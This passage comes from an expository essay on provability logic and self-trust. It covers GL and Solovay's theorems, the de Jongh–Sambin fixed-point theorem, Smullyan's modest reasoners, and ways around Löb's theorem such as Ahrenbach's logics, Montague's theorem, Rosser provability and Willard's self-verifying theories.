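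A diagram shows only that some translation is unprovable. For example, reflection fails at world 1 in the table above, yet PA proves it for 0 = 0. The theorem also covers only formulas without "for all" and "there is". Kogure and Kurahashi recall in *Finite Kripke models and provability interpretations in quantified modal logic* (2026) Franco Montagna's result that the version of GL with quantifiers is complete neither for diagrams nor for arithmetic. Valery Vardanyan later showed that a better choice of axioms can't repair this, because no mechanical procedure lists all the valid principles.

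GL is the provability logic of every theory that includes a modest amount of arithmetic and proves no false claim that some number passes a mechanical test. It therefore still applies to a reasoner who adds true axioms in the hope of escaping Löb's theorem.

Theories that do prove such falsehoods can have a different logic. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) includes a general version of Solovay's theorem that covers these theories, checked in Lean, another proof assistant. For PA with □⊥ added as an axiom, the logic is GL plus □⊥. Every formula that begins with □ is then a theorem, because a reasoner with this logic believes that he believes everything.

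### Taking the self-reference out

The diagonal lemma supplies sentences that refer to themselves, but does not explain what they come to. In 1975 de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved a theorem that does. Call p *guarded* in a formula A(p) if every occurrence of p lies under a □, as in ¬□p or □(p → q). The fixed-point theorem says that there is then a formula H, containing no p and no letters that are not already in A, such that GL proves

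H ↔ A(H).

Any other formula with this property is provably equivalent to H. So the self-referential sentence has exactly one meaning, up to provable equivalence in GL, and we can state it without self-reference.

If p is equivalent to A(p) and p is guarded, the truth of p at a world depends only on what is true at the worlds it sees. At a dead end, every formula that begins with □ is true, which fixes the value of p. That fixes p at the worlds that see only dead ends, then at the worlds that see only those and dead ends, and so on. Any two solutions therefore agree at every world.

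Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* finds solutions in this way when p is the only letter. One only has to work through a row of worlds, numbered as before, and the number of □s in A limits how many worlds one must check before the value of p stops changing. The first three columns of results below give the value of p.

| Equivalence | What p says of itself | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | Solution |
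|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p ↔ ¬□p | "I am not provable" | false | true | true | ¬□⊥ |
| p ↔ □p | "I am provable" | true | true | true | ⊤ |
| p ↔ □¬p | "I am refutable" | true | false | false | □⊥ |

(⊤ stands for any tautology.)

In the first row, □p is true at the dead end, so p is false there. World 1 sees a world where p is false, so □p is false and p is true, and the same goes for every later world. So p and ¬□⊥ are both true at exactly the worlds that see another world. Gödel's G is therefore equivalent to "PA is consistent". Likewise, if the beliefs of Smullyan's visitor obey GL, the native's remark means that the native is a knight if and only if the visitor is consistent.

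The second row is Henkin's sentence, which is true at every world and so provable, as Löb found. The third row describes a sentence p that PA refutes if and only if p is true. At the dead end, □¬p is true, so p is true. Every other world sees that dead end, where ¬p is false, so □¬p and p are false at those worlds. So p is equivalent to □⊥, "PA is inconsistent". If PA is sound, p is false, but PA cannot refute it, because that would mean proving PA's own consistency.

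The fourth case, p ↔ (□p → q), contains a second letter, and this time the answer depends on q as well as on the world's position. Arbital's procedure for such formulas first replaces □p with ⊤, which leaves ⊤ → q, or simply q. It then substitutes q for p under the box in the original formula, which gives □q → q. This is a solution if □q → q is equivalent to □(□q → q) → q. By Löb's axiom, □(□q → q) implies □q. Conversely, q implies □q → q, so □q implies □(□q → q). The two boxed formulas are therefore equivalent, and either can replace the other.

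This equivalence, with φ in place of q, defined ψ in the proof of Löb's theorem. The sentence "if this sentence is provable, then φ" is equivalent to reflection for φ. So in the absurd example, ψ is equivalent to the conditional that the argument assumed.

The theorem extends to sentences that refer to one another. Let p be the sentence "r is provable" and r the sentence "p is not provable", so that p ↔ □r and r ↔ ¬□p. Then p is true only at world 0, and r is true only from world 2 onwards. So p is equivalent to □⊥, and r is equivalent to ¬□□⊥, the sentence "PA does not prove its own inconsistency".

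Without the guard, the method cannot start, because the value of p at the dead end can depend on itself. In p ↔ ¬p, no value fits. This is the liar paradox, and a system that proved such an equivalence would be inconsistent. By contrast, every formula solves p ↔ p, "this sentence is true". Guarding is sufficient for a unique solution but not always necessary. For example, p is unguarded in p ↔ (p ∨ ¬p), but the only solution is ⊤. Arbital describes finding an exact condition as an open problem.

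### The same guard in programs

Programmers often define a thing in terms of itself. For example, an endless list of ones can be defined as a list whose first item is 1 and whose remainder is that same list. A computer can produce as many items as needed because it gets the first item before it has to use the definition again. If the list is defined only as equal to itself, the computer never gets a first item, much as p ↔ p doesn't determine whether p is true.

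Some languages enforce the difference with an operator ▷, pronounced "later". If A is a type of data, ▷A is the type of data of kind A that become available one step later. nLab's *Löb's theorem*, an entry in a collaborative mathematics wiki, gives the rule as

(▷A → A) → A.

If we can make an A now from an A that will be available at the next step, then we can make an A without being given one. For example, we can make the infinite list of ones by putting a 1 in front of the list that will be available at the next step. Self-reference delayed by a step is safe for the same reason as self-reference under a □, and the definition also has a unique solution.

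The operators ▷ and □ are not interchangeable. Data that exist now will still exist later, so A → ▷A holds, whereas φ → □φ often fails for provability. The rule for ▷ is also stronger than Löb's axiom, which has a □ in front of both the premise and the conclusion. The same rule for □ would be (□φ → φ) → φ. With ⊥ for φ, classical logic reduces this to □⊥, so the system would prove its own inconsistency. Logics for ▷ avoid this because in them "not not A" does not generally imply A.

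In programming, the reflection principle □A → A corresponds to an interpreter, which takes the code of a program that yields an A and runs it to get the A. According to nLab, if Löb's theorem applies to a language in which every program finishes, it implies that the language can't contain an interpreter for itself. With such an interpreter, one could write a program of any type, including a type that has no members.

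### Reflection as an axiom

Solovay also asked which modal formulas are true under every translation, whether or not PA can prove them. Reflection, □φ → φ, is one of them if PA is sound. The answer is a second logic, GLS. *Uniform Lyndon Interpolation via Non-wellfounded Proofs* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2026) defines GLS as the logic whose axioms are all the theorems of GL and □φ → φ for every φ, with modus ponens as the only rule.

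GLS cannot include the necessitation rule, because the rule would make it inconsistent. Reflection for ⊥ is □⊥ → ⊥, which expresses the consistency of PA. Necessitation would give □(□⊥ → ⊥), from which Löb's axiom would give □⊥, and reflection would then give ⊥. Without necessitation, one can assert in GLS that PA is consistent, but not that PA proves it.

GLS suits a person who trusts PA, because it sets out what he may conclude about PA from that trust. It lacks the necessitation rule, so he cannot infer that PA proves its own soundness. The □ still means "PA proves", so GLS does not describe a system with general trust in its own proofs.

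Each theorem of GLS requires trusting proofs of only certain sentences. If GLS proves A, then A follows in GL from reflection for the sentences φ such that □φ occurs in A. For instance, ¬□⊥ requires reflection only for ⊥, while ¬□□⊥ requires it for □⊥ and ⊥. This reduction also makes GLS decidable, since it turns the question of whether GLS proves A into a question about what GL proves, and GL is decidable.

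When a system is not sound, some instances of reflection are false, and its logic as judged from outside changes. Saitou and Noguchi have checked in Lean a classification of these logics that Lev Beklemishev completed in 1990. A sound theory gives GLS. A theory that proves some falsehoods, but never a false claim that some number passes a mechanical test, gives a weaker logic called D. D keeps ¬□⊥ and the principle that if the theory proves □φ ∨ □ψ, it proves φ or it proves ψ. Theories that do prove false claims of that kind keep less of reflection. For example, PA with □⊥ added wrongly proves itself inconsistent, so reflection for □⊥ is false.

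The Lean project covers most of the results in this section, including Löb's theorem, the fixed-point theorem with its uniqueness clause, and both of Solovay's theorems. The authors completed Solovay's main theorem in April 2025 without AI-generated code, and as far as they know, no one had mechanized it before. For the classification, they decided on the statements and the strategy and left most of the detailed proofs to the AI model Claude. That work and reorganizing the code took about three weeks in total.

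Such checking has already settled one dispute in this field. In 1983, Silvio Valentini published a proof that derivations in GL never need detours through formulas that aren't part of the conclusion. Others claimed to find a gap in it, and several published replacements. According to Becker and Sierra Miranda, a computer formalization eventually showed that Valentini had been right. Saitou and Noguchi's library is still incomplete in a few places. They have not yet formalized the proof that D is the logic one gets by judging a theory's provability from a slightly stronger theory, which adds reflection only for claims that some number passes a mechanical test.

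## The view that a reasoner should trust its claims only one by one

GL describes which instances of reflection a system like PA can prove, but not which ones a reasoner should accept. The most cautious policy is to accept □φ → φ one sentence at a time, on grounds that concern φ itself, which usually means only after coming to believe φ. Smullyan worked out what such a reasoner can and can't believe, first in a conference paper, *Logicians who reason about themselves* (1986), and then in *Forever Undecided*. He describes this "modest" reasoner more than he recommends him, but his results make up most of the case for the view.

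### Reasoners who know how they reason

Smullyan sorts reasoners by how much they know about their own reasoning. As before, □p means that the reasoner believes p or will.

- **Type 1** believes every tautology and draws the consequences of his beliefs.
- **Type 2** also knows that he draws them (distribution).
- **Type 3** also notices what he believes (necessitation).
- **Type 4** also knows that he notices it (introspection).

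A type 4 reasoner thus satisfies the three derivability conditions. The series stops there because a type 4 reasoner already knows that he is of type 4. Each such reasoner can prove about himself whatever we can prove by propositional logic about all type 4 reasoners.

Löb's proof also needs a fixed point. Smullyan calls a reasoner *reflexive* if for every q there is some p such that the reasoner believes p ↔ (□p → q). PA proves these equivalences using the diagonal lemma. A person can get them by visiting Löb's Island, where for any q some native will tell him, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then q." The native is a knight if and only if this statement is true.

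A *modest* reasoner believes □p → p only if he believes p. In these terms, Löb's theorem states that every reflexive reasoner of type 4 is modest. Smullyan also proves the converse, that every modest reasoner of type 4 is reflexive.

The definition of "modest" is looser than the word suggests, because a reasoner can satisfy it either by declining to accept reflection for p or by accepting it and then believing p. The man who convinced himself that the number of stars is even was modest in this sense. As advice, the view therefore needs a further condition, that general confidence in one's own reasoning is not a ground for accepting reflection.

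### Believing in one's own consistency

The conceited visitor to the island of knights and knaves believed that he was never wrong. Suppose a second visitor, of type 4, believes only the weaker claim that he is consistent. He believes the rules of the island, and a native tells him, "You will never believe that I am a knight." Let k be the proposition that the native is a knight.

| Step | The visitor's thought | In symbols |
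|---|---|---|
| 1 | He is a knight exactly if I never believe that he is. | k ↔ ¬□k |
| 2 | If I believed he was a knight, I would believe what he said. | □k → □¬□k |
| 3 | I would also notice that I believed he was a knight. | □k → □□k |
| 4 | So I would be inconsistent. | □k → □⊥ |
| 5 | But I am consistent. | ¬□⊥ |
| 6 | So I will never believe that he is a knight. | ¬□k |
| 7 | That is what he said, so he is a knight. | k |
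| 8 | I now believe that he is a knight. | □k |

Steps 6 and 8 contradict each other, so the visitor has become inconsistent. The problem starts at step 5, since the first four steps only tell him what would happen if he came to believe k. This argument is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem with belief in place of proof.

Like the conceited visitor, he could have avoided inconsistency by doubting the rules of the island. Smullyan sees no general reason why a type 4 reasoner should not believe in his own consistency. But a reflexive reasoner can't avoid the problem by doubting the island's rules. Taking ⊥ for q gives him a sentence p for which he believes p ↔ (□p → ⊥), which is equivalent to p ↔ ¬□p. This sentence plays the same role as the native's remark, so the same argument works without the island. A reflexive type 4 reasoner who believes that he is consistent therefore becomes inconsistent.

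The reasoner can also foresee this, because the argument uses only what he knows about himself. He believes □¬□⊥ → □⊥, or "if I ever believe that I am consistent, I will be inconsistent." He is, in Smullyan's phrase, rightly "afraid" to believe in his own consistency.

### A cure that works if the patient believes in it

A type 4 reasoner with rheumatism hears that the island's sulphur baths might help him. His doctor, whom he trusts completely, says that the cure is largely psychological, and that if he believes it will work, it will. The patient therefore believes □C → C, where C is the proposition that the cure will work. He takes the cure, but the next day he starts to worry, because he has no evidence for C or that he will ever believe C. A native then tells him, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then the cure will work."

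The patient supposes that he comes to believe the native is a knight. He would then believe the native's statement, and he would notice that he believed the native to be a knight. From these two beliefs he would conclude that the cure will work, and according to the doctor, it would then work. So if he ever believes that the native is a knight, the cure will work. The native said exactly this, so the native is a knight. The patient now believes this and concludes that the cure will work, which it does if the doctor was right.

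This is Löb's argument, with k as the fixed point. A reflexive patient would not need to hear the native's remark, because he already has a sentence that serves the same purpose in the argument, so he would believe in the cure once he believed his doctor.

The patient and the man with the stars reach their conclusions by the same steps, but the patient had a reason to accept reflection for C, based on what the doctor knew about the effects of belief on rheumatism. The other man relied only on himself. Löb's argument applies equally to both cases because it uses the conditional but not the grounds for it. The advice to accept reflection claim by claim separates the two cases, and under it the patient may keep his belief. Artificial agents can use beliefs like the patient's to cooperate. If the doctor was wrong, the patient has been misled about one claim, and the mistake need not spread to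 his other claims.

### The case for modesty

The modest reasoner loses no theorems, because by Löb's theorem any proof of □φ → φ can be turned into a proof of φ. He therefore never needs an instance of reflection that he can't prove. A reasoner who adds reflection to PA as an axiom scheme does get new theorems, including the consistency of PA, but he then has a stronger system and must again decide whether to trust its proofs.

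A proof of his own consistency would give a reasoner little reason to trust himself, since an inconsistent system can also prove its own consistency. Smullyan compares trusting a system on these grounds to trusting a person because he claims to be always truthful.

An outsider can do better, as Smullyan shows in *Forever Undecided*. He imagines a machine that prints sentences, some of them about what it can print. □X means "this machine can print X". The machine's axioms are the tautologies, distribution, introspection and equivalences that let sentences refer to themselves. It can print an axiom at any stage. Once it has printed X and X → Y, it can print Y, and once it has printed X, it can print □X.

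All the axioms are true of the machine. Introspection, for example, is the axiom that if the machine can print X, it can print □X, which the last rule guarantees. Suppose the machine prints a false sentence, and consider the first one. It isn't an axiom. If it is Y, derived from X and X → Y, the machine printed both of those earlier, so they are true, and so is Y. If it has the form □X, the machine had already printed X, so □X is true. The machine therefore never prints a false sentence. This makes it consistent, but it meets the conditions of Löb's theorem and so can never print the sentence expressing its own consistency.

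The same reasoning shows that a person who believes exactly the theorems of GL, reading □ as "I believe", has no false beliefs. He can't give this proof himself, because it concerns the truth of all his beliefs at once and would establish his consistency. He can still prove whatever follows about him by propositional logic.

The outsider relies on the axioms here, and modesty alone would not be enough. A reasoner who believes everything is modest, since he believes p whatever p is. Even a consistent reasoner who believes he is inconsistent, whom Smullyan calls "queer", can be modest.

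Still, believing in one's own accuracy is worse. A reasoner who accepts GLS as a description of himself can stay consistent only by failing to notice some of his own beliefs. He believes that he is consistent, but never believes that he believes it. Since he also accepts introspection, he wrongly thinks that he would notice this belief if he had it.

Modesty also has a drawback. A consistent modest reasoner of type 4 can never believe, of any proposition, that he will never believe it, just as PA, if consistent, cannot prove of any sentence that it has no proof. This seems tolerable for belief, where □p covers everything he will ever come to believe.

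This view is harder to apply to knowledge. Ahrenbach considers a modest notion of knowledge, on which a person knows that her knowledge is true only for the propositions she actually knows. That would mean giving up the axiom that whatever one knows is true, and Ahrenbach does not defend this step.

### Conclusions not yet reached

The main objection to the view is that a modest reasoner cannot endorse conclusions he has not yet reached. Suppose an engineer must sign an order today that opens a bridge tomorrow if his overnight calculations show that it will hold. If he signs because he thinks the order is safe, he relies on □φ → φ, where φ is the claim that the bridge will hold. If he is a reflexive reasoner of type 4 and accepts this conditional out of confidence in his own reasoning, he will conclude that the bridge will hold before he has calculated anything. If he follows the modest advice,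 he has no opinion today on whether the result will be right. Ordinary engineers trust the calculation while leaving its result open, which Löb's theorem rules out for a reflexive reasoner of type 4.

Even weaker forms of confidence are unavailable. Smullyan calls a reasoner *stable* if he believes p whenever he believes that he believes p (□p). A consistent modest reasoner can be stable, but if he is, he can't believe it. He would have to accept □□⊥ → □⊥, which is reflection for □⊥. Because he is modest, he would then believe □⊥, and because he is stable, he would believe ⊥.

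An outsider who has proved the reasoner consistent can't help by telling him so. The reasoner would take this as a claim about all his beliefs, including the new one, and believing it would make them inconsistent. He could safely accept that the beliefs he held before the conversation were consistent, but then he would be trusting a weaker system than the one he now has.

The modest reasoner can reply that he has a proof of each conclusion he reaches. He checks the proof of φ and believes φ because of it, and □φ → φ then follows trivially. So he can endorse every conclusion he reaches, and the only thing he can't do is endorse one before he has proved it.

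This is a good reply if the decision can wait until the reasoner has a proof and has checked it. That is usually the case in pure mathematics, where nobody needs to use a theorem before someone has proved it. It is also the case for the engineer if he can wait until morning to sign the order. He can then make a habit of checking before he acts, without needing a theory of why the habit works.

The reply fails if he has to commit himself first, for instance by setting the gates to open automatically when the computer reports a result. It is also weak if he remembers proving φ but has lost the proof. This hardly matters for Smullyan's immortal reasoners, because a stable reasoner who believes □φ will eventually believe φ, but a reasoner with a deadline may have to redo all the work to get from □φ to φ.

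Trusting claims only one by one does not help a reasoner answer questions about all future conclusions together, such as whether to keep using its present method or hand the work to a successor whose conclusions nobody can check in advance. Each conclusion might pass its check later, but the reasoner must choose a method before there are any conclusions to check.

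## The view that one of Löb's assumptions should be dropped

One alternative to accepting a modest reasoner is to change the reasoner so that Löb's theorem no longer applies to him. Löb's proof requires a self-referential sentence, necessitation, distribution and introspection, so removing any of them blocks it. The reasoner still may not be able to trust himself safely, because the remaining assumptions may lead to a contradiction by another route.

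### Ahrenbach's logics without introspection

Introspection seems the easiest of these assumptions to give up, because people often don't know what they know. Ahrenbach proposes dropping it from the standard logics of knowledge and belief. Here Kφ means "the reasoner knows φ" and □φ means "the reasoner believes φ".

- **S4**, a logic of knowledge, has distribution, necessitation, introspection and the truth axiom Kφ → φ.
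- **S5** adds negative introspection, ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ ("if I don't know φ, I know that I don't").
- **KD45**, a logic of belief, has both kinds of introspection but replaces the truth axiom with consistency, ¬□⊥.

The truth axiom, which S4 and S5 include, is reflection for every sentence. If a reasoner who obeys either system can form the self-referential sentences in Löb's proof, he can therefore use Löb's rule to derive every sentence, including false ones. KD45 has reflection only for ⊥, as its consistency axiom, but a reasoner who obeys it and can form those sentences can still use Löb's rule to derive ⊥.

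Ahrenbach's own logics keep the truth axiom for knowledge and consistency for belief. They also keep distribution and necessitation for both, and add that whatever one knows one believes. They leave out introspection. In its place, he ties belief to knowledge with an axiom he calls Reasonable Belief:

□φ → ¬□¬Kφ.

Someone who believes that it is raining, for example, does not also believe that he doesn't know it. Ahrenbach considers a stronger axiom, □φ → □Kφ, by which the reasoner takes all his beliefs to be knowledge. Ahrenbach rejects it because he considers it overconfident and because it would bring introspection back. (If believing φ implies believing that I know φ, and knowing implies believing, then believing φ also implies believing that I believe φ.) His other logic replaces Reasonable Belief with the weaker Supported Belief, □φ → ¬K¬Kφ. This allows a reasoner who believes φ to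 believe that he doesn't know it, as long as he doesn't know that he doesn't know it.

Löb's axiom fails for belief in these logics, because their diagrams can include a world that sees itself, like the one described earlier. Smullyan's visitor who believed in his own consistency could also no longer argue himself into inconsistency, because his argument needed the step from "I believe he is a knight" to "I believe that I believe it".

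### Montague's theorem

Blocking Löb's theorem is not enough to make Ahrenbach's knowledge operator safe. The logician Richard Montague proved in 1963 that the truth axiom and necessitation are already inconsistent together, given self-reference. Gorbow (2023), in *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes*, states the result for PA with an added predicate K for knowledge. The proof uses a sentence δ for which

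δ ↔ ¬Kδ.

Suppose the reasoner knows δ. Then δ is true by the truth axiom, so he doesn't know δ by the equivalence. This contradicts the supposition, so he doesn't know δ, and δ is true by the equivalence. We have now proved δ, so he knows δ by necessitation, which is a contradiction.

The argument uses neither introspection nor distribution. Both of Ahrenbach's logics contain the truth axiom and necessitation for K, so both become inconsistent as soon as the reasoner can form δ. Ahrenbach can't reply that his reasoners lack such sentences, because he objects to S4, S5 and KD45 on the grounds that a logic for human-like agents must allow for them. One of his own examples is a symbolic version of "this proposition is not believed by me". He proves that his logics are sound and complete for suitable diagrams of worlds, but these results are for the logics without self-referential sentences,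 and S5 has results of the same kind. He does not discuss Montague's theorem.

The theorem also limits what dropping an assumption can achieve. If we read K as "I believe", the truth axiom becomes general self-trust. A reasoner who can form δ and notices what he believes therefore can't have general self-trust, even if he gives up introspection or distribution. In *Modal logical aspects of provability predicates and consistency statements*, Kogure and Kurahashi (2025) draw the corresponding conclusion for arithmetic, namely that no formula that PA proves of exactly the codes of its theorems satisfies reflection for every sentence.

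### Belief without introspection

Ahrenbach's belief operator doesn't obey the truth axiom, so Montague's argument doesn't apply to it directly. But Reasonable Belief causes a separate problem, which involves a sentence b equivalent to "I don't believe b".

| Line | The reasoner proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b ↔ ¬□b | self-reference |
| 2 | □b → □¬□b | necessitation and distribution, from 1 |
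| 3 | ¬□b → ¬Kb | knowledge implies belief |
| 4 | □¬□b → □¬Kb | necessitation and distribution, from 3 |
| 5 | □b → □¬Kb | logic, from 2 and 4 |
| 6 | □b → ¬□¬Kb | Reasonable Belief |
| 7 | ¬□b | logic, from 5 and 6 |
| 8 | b | logic, from 1 and 7 |
| 9 | □b | necessitation, from 8 |

Lines 7 and 9 contradict each other. The derivation doesn't use the truth axiom, so weakening the account of knowledge would not remove the contradiction from Reasonable Belief. The derivation fails for Supported Belief, which forbids only knowing that one doesn't know b. However, that logic still has the knowledge operator that Montague's theorem rules out.

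If no axiom connects belief to knowledge, the belief operator has distribution, necessitation and consistency, which make up the logic KD. Kurahashi (2018), in *Rosser provability and normal modal logics*, found an arithmetical formula whose logic is exactly KD. The diagonal lemma applies to every arithmetical formula, so a reasoner of this kind can have every self-referential sentence that PA has, including b, and remain consistent. He can also prove ¬□⊥, "I never believe an absurdity".

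### Believing whichever proof comes first

Kurahashi's formula expresses a kind of provability that Barkley Rosser introduced in 1936 to improve Gödel's first theorem. A sentence φ is *Rosser provable* if some number codes a proof of φ and no number up to that one codes a proof of ¬φ. A reasoner who follows this definition works through all the proofs in order and accepts φ when he reaches a proof of it, unless he has already reached a refutation. If PA is consistent, he accepts exactly PA's theorems, because no theorem has a refutation.

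PA proves that 0 = 1 is not Rosser provable. Some number n codes a PA proof that 0 is not 1, and PA can verify by calculation that no number up to n codes a proof of 0 = 1. A proof of 0 = 1 with a larger code would not make 0 = 1 Rosser provable, because the proof that 0 is not 1 has a smaller code. The same argument works for any sentence that PA refutes. If □ means Rosser provability, PA therefore proves reflection for the sentences it refutes as well as those it proves, whereas with ordinary provability Löb's theorem allows reflection only for those it proves.

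By Gödel's second theorem, Rosser provability must violate distribution or introspection. Distribution can fail because PA cannot prove its own consistency. If PA were inconsistent, proofs of φ and of φ → ψ might come before their refutations while a refutation of ψ comes before any proof of ψ. Introspection may fail for a similar reason. PA can prove that if φ is Rosser provable, then the statement "φ is Rosser provable" has a proof, but it may be unable to rule out an earlier refutation of that statement.

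Which of the two fails depends on the order in which the proofs are listed. Kurahashi chose an order that preserves distribution. His list follows PA's usual proofs unless a certain sign of inconsistency appears. If it does, the list switches to a new order based on a finite, consistent stock of sentences. Sentences that follow from the stock come before their negations, and all others come after. The Rosser-provable sentences are then those that follow from the stock, so they still obey distribution. The switch never happens if PA is consistent, but PA can't prove that it never happens, so Kurahashi had to make distribution hold in both cases.

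Solomon Feferman had earlier found another notion of provability that obeys at least KD. Under this notion, φ is provable if it follows from a consistent initial stretch of PA's axioms. PA then proves that no absurdity is provable in this sense, because none follows from consistent axioms. Introspection fails here for the simpler reason that no calculation can confirm in general that a stretch of axioms is consistent.

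These constructions show that a reasoner can believe in his own consistency without becoming inconsistent, but this belief is weaker than it seems. Rosser's reasoner proves only that he never accepts 0 = 1 under a rule that would reject a late proof of it. He hasn't proved that no proof of 0 = 1 exists, which is what someone who doubts the axioms of arithmetic would like to know.

The engineer who must sign an order before calculating whether the bridge will hold also gains little, because the argument above for reflection starts from a proof or a refutation of the claim, and he has neither yet. A reasoner also can't drop introspection just by leaving it off a list of axioms. PA proves introspection for ordinary provability, and a reasoner who knows at least as much arithmetic will prove it too. A reasoner without introspection must therefore mean something other than ordinary provability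 by "I believe".

### Introspection without distribution

One might prefer to keep introspection and give up distribution. Some Rosser predicates also behave this way, and Toshiyasu Arai constructed the first of them. A reasoner who lacks distribution in this sense may still draw every consequence of his beliefs, but he can't prove that he always does.

The loss is larger than that. Suppose the reasoner can prove, for every φ, that he never believes both φ and ¬φ. Suppose also that when he has proved two sentences equivalent, he can prove that he believes one if and only if he believes the other. Take b again. Since b is equivalent to ¬□b, he can prove □b → □¬□b, and introspection gives □b → □□b. If he believed b, he would therefore believe both □b and ¬□b, so he concludes ¬□b. This is equivalent to b, so he has proved b, and necessitation gives □b, a contradiction. The argument doesn't use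 distribution. To keep introspection and this form of consistency, he must sometimes be unable to prove that he treats equivalent sentences alike.

The result depends on what one means by consistency. Kogure and Kurahashi survey the known combinations, four of which show the trade-offs. In the last row, "one premise only" means that if the reasoner has proved φ → ψ, he can prove □φ → □ψ.

| Notion of provability | Distribution | Introspection | Proves "never 0 = 1" | Proves "never both φ and ¬φ" |
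|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | yes | no | no |
| Rosser, Kurahashi's order | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Rosser, Arai's order | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Weakened distribution | one premise only | yes | yes | no |

In the last case, the reasoner can't assume that he can combine his beliefs. He may be sure that he never believes 0 = 1 and still be unable to rule out believing φ and ¬φ separately. A similar problem arises if belief means high probability, since two claims can each be likely when their conjunction is not.

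Weakening introspection slightly doesn't help either. Kogure and Kurahashi report Lorenzo Sacchetti's result that a notion of provability with distribution, and only □φ → □□□φ in place of introspection, still obeys a relative of Löb's axiom, □(□□φ → φ) → □φ. The reasoner therefore still cannot prove his own consistency.

### Giving up multiplication

Dan Willard, a computer scientist and logician, weakened the arithmetic instead. His *self-verifying* theories prove their own consistency in a more ordinary sense than Rosser's. This is possible because they don't include the assumption that any two numbers have a product, which logicians call the totality of multiplication. One can still state in these theories that 6 times 7 is 42 and reason about products that exist, but one can't prove that there is always a number large enough to be the product.

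Proofs have code numbers, and if they are coded economically as strings of digits, joining two proofs gives a code about as large as the product of the original codes. PA's argument for distribution relies on being able to join any two proofs. One can't assume this in a theory that doesn't prove that all products exist.

Willard's theories prove their own consistency from an axiom stating that the whole system, including that axiom, proves no contradiction. Such an axiom is easy to write, but adding one to PA would make the system inconsistent. Willard showed, reasoning from outside the theories, that certain weak theories remain consistent when one is added.

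Small additions can make Willard's systems fail. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (Willard 2011) recounts that two of them fail if one adds the assumption that multiplication is total. These two concern proofs by semantic tableaux, a method that uses no intermediate lemmas. Another system allows modus ponens for simple sentences, but fails if one extends the rule to sentences of the form "for every x there is a y". Willard did find that one can safely add a total operation modelled on a computer's floating-point multiplication, so a reasoner of this kind can still use a form of multiplication.

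The axiom gives the reasoner no evidence that he is consistent. The outside proof would give him evidence, but it uses stronger mathematics than he accepts.

### Restricting necessitation

Montague's argument implies that anyone who wants general self-trust has to drop necessitation or self-reference, or else change the logic itself, as Priest does, with the drawbacks described earlier. GLS, which has reflection for every sentence, is consistent because it lacks the necessitation rule.

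Partly restricting the rule that the knower knows whatever the system proves may not be enough to avoid the contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) gives a version of Montague's proof that doesn't use the general rule. It assumes the truth axiom, and that the knower knows the theorems of arithmetic, the consequences of what he knows and every instance of the truth axiom. One has to deny that he knows the truth axiom. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) presents this as a possible solution to the paradox, in which everything he knows is true but he doesn't know that this is so in general.

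An outside observer could reasonably describe a knower as someone whose conclusions are true even though he doesn't accept that they are. This resembles the position of PA, whose instances of reflection are all true but not all provable in PA. But it doesn't help a reasoner who wants to rely on himself, because he needs to accept that his conclusions are true.

Gorbow keeps necessitation but restates the truth axiom. His theory adds a truth predicate T to arithmetic and replaces the list of conditionals Kφ → φ with the single axiom "for every sentence x, if K(x) then T(x)". It also has a rule for inferring φ from a proof of T(φ). Montague's argument fails because the theory doesn't have the conditional T(φ) → φ for every φ. If the reasoner supposes that he knows δ, he can infer that δ is true, but he can't then infer δ.

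This reasoner can say, in one sentence, that everything he knows is true. For sentences purely about numbers, he can even prove Kφ → φ, because his truth predicate works as expected there. But the theory can't prove that whatever it proves is known. Gorbow notes that proving this would conflict with Gödel's second theorem if the theory also proves that no absurdity is known. So the reasoner trusts his knowledge but can't show that all his future proofs will give him knowledge. Suppose he must decide today whether to act if a machine finds a proof of φ tomorrow. Although he can infer φ from "I know φ", he can't in general infer "I know φ" from "the machine will find a proof".

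### Operators and predicates

Defenders of standard epistemic logic give up self-reference. In S5, K is an *operator* that attaches to a sentence to form a longer one, as "not" does. In Gorbow's theory, K is a *predicate* that applies to the code number of a sentence. The diagonal lemma works for predicates because a sentence can contain a numeral for its own code, or a description of it. A sentence can't contain itself as a proper part, so having an operator doesn't automatically give us a sentence such as δ. Without such sentences, S5 is consistent, and its reasoner knows every instance of the truth axiom.

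Montague drew this conclusion himself. In *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower*, Grim quotes his view that if necessity is a predicate, "virtually all of modal logic, even the weak system S1, must be sacrificed", whereas operators have natural interpretations. *Doxic paradoxes without self-reference* (2010) reports that Richmond Thomason found similar paradoxes about belief and drew the same conclusion.

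Ahrenbach objects that these logics already allow self-reference when they include common knowledge, which can be described as a sentence c equivalent to "φ, and everybody knows c". But one can accept common knowledge without accepting δ. In a diagram of worlds, one can always find truth values that satisfy the equivalence for c, but none satisfy δ ↔ ¬Kδ if every world sees itself, as the truth axiom requires. If δ were false at a world, Kδ would be true there, and so would δ. So δ would have to be true at every world, which would make Kδ true and δ false.

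His stronger objection is that people can say "I don't know this sentence", and a logic that excludes such sentences leaves out something people can think about. Perlis argues that modal logics are no safer than predicate ones when both have the same means of self-reference. Grim demonstrates this with a system that codes each formula as a sentence rather than a number. An operator that applies to these codes satisfies a version of the diagonal lemma and falls into the same paradox, while an ordinary operator, which applies directly to the formula, remains consistent. Conversely, Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque showed in 1986 that a predicate is safe if one restricts it to what an operator could express. Safety therefore depends on how much the language can express, and making K an operator is only a common way of limiting that. Parent (2016), in *A new modal liar*, goes further and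 argues that a paradox like the liar arises for operators even without the necessitation rule.

The operator view also limits a reasoner who wants to assess his own methods. He can accept Kφ → φ for each φ individually, but without additional formal resources he can't say "everything I know is true" or "some of my beliefs are false", because these statements need a variable where the operator takes a sentence.

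Refusing self-reference for K also doesn't remove self-reference from arithmetic. Suppose the reasoner knows PA and follows a program that lists his conclusions. Some arithmetical formula describes which sentences the program lists, and the diagonal lemma applies to that formula. If he wants to know whether he can rely on the program, he is asking for reflection for this formula, and the safety of K doesn't help him get it.

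## The view that a system should trust only weaker systems

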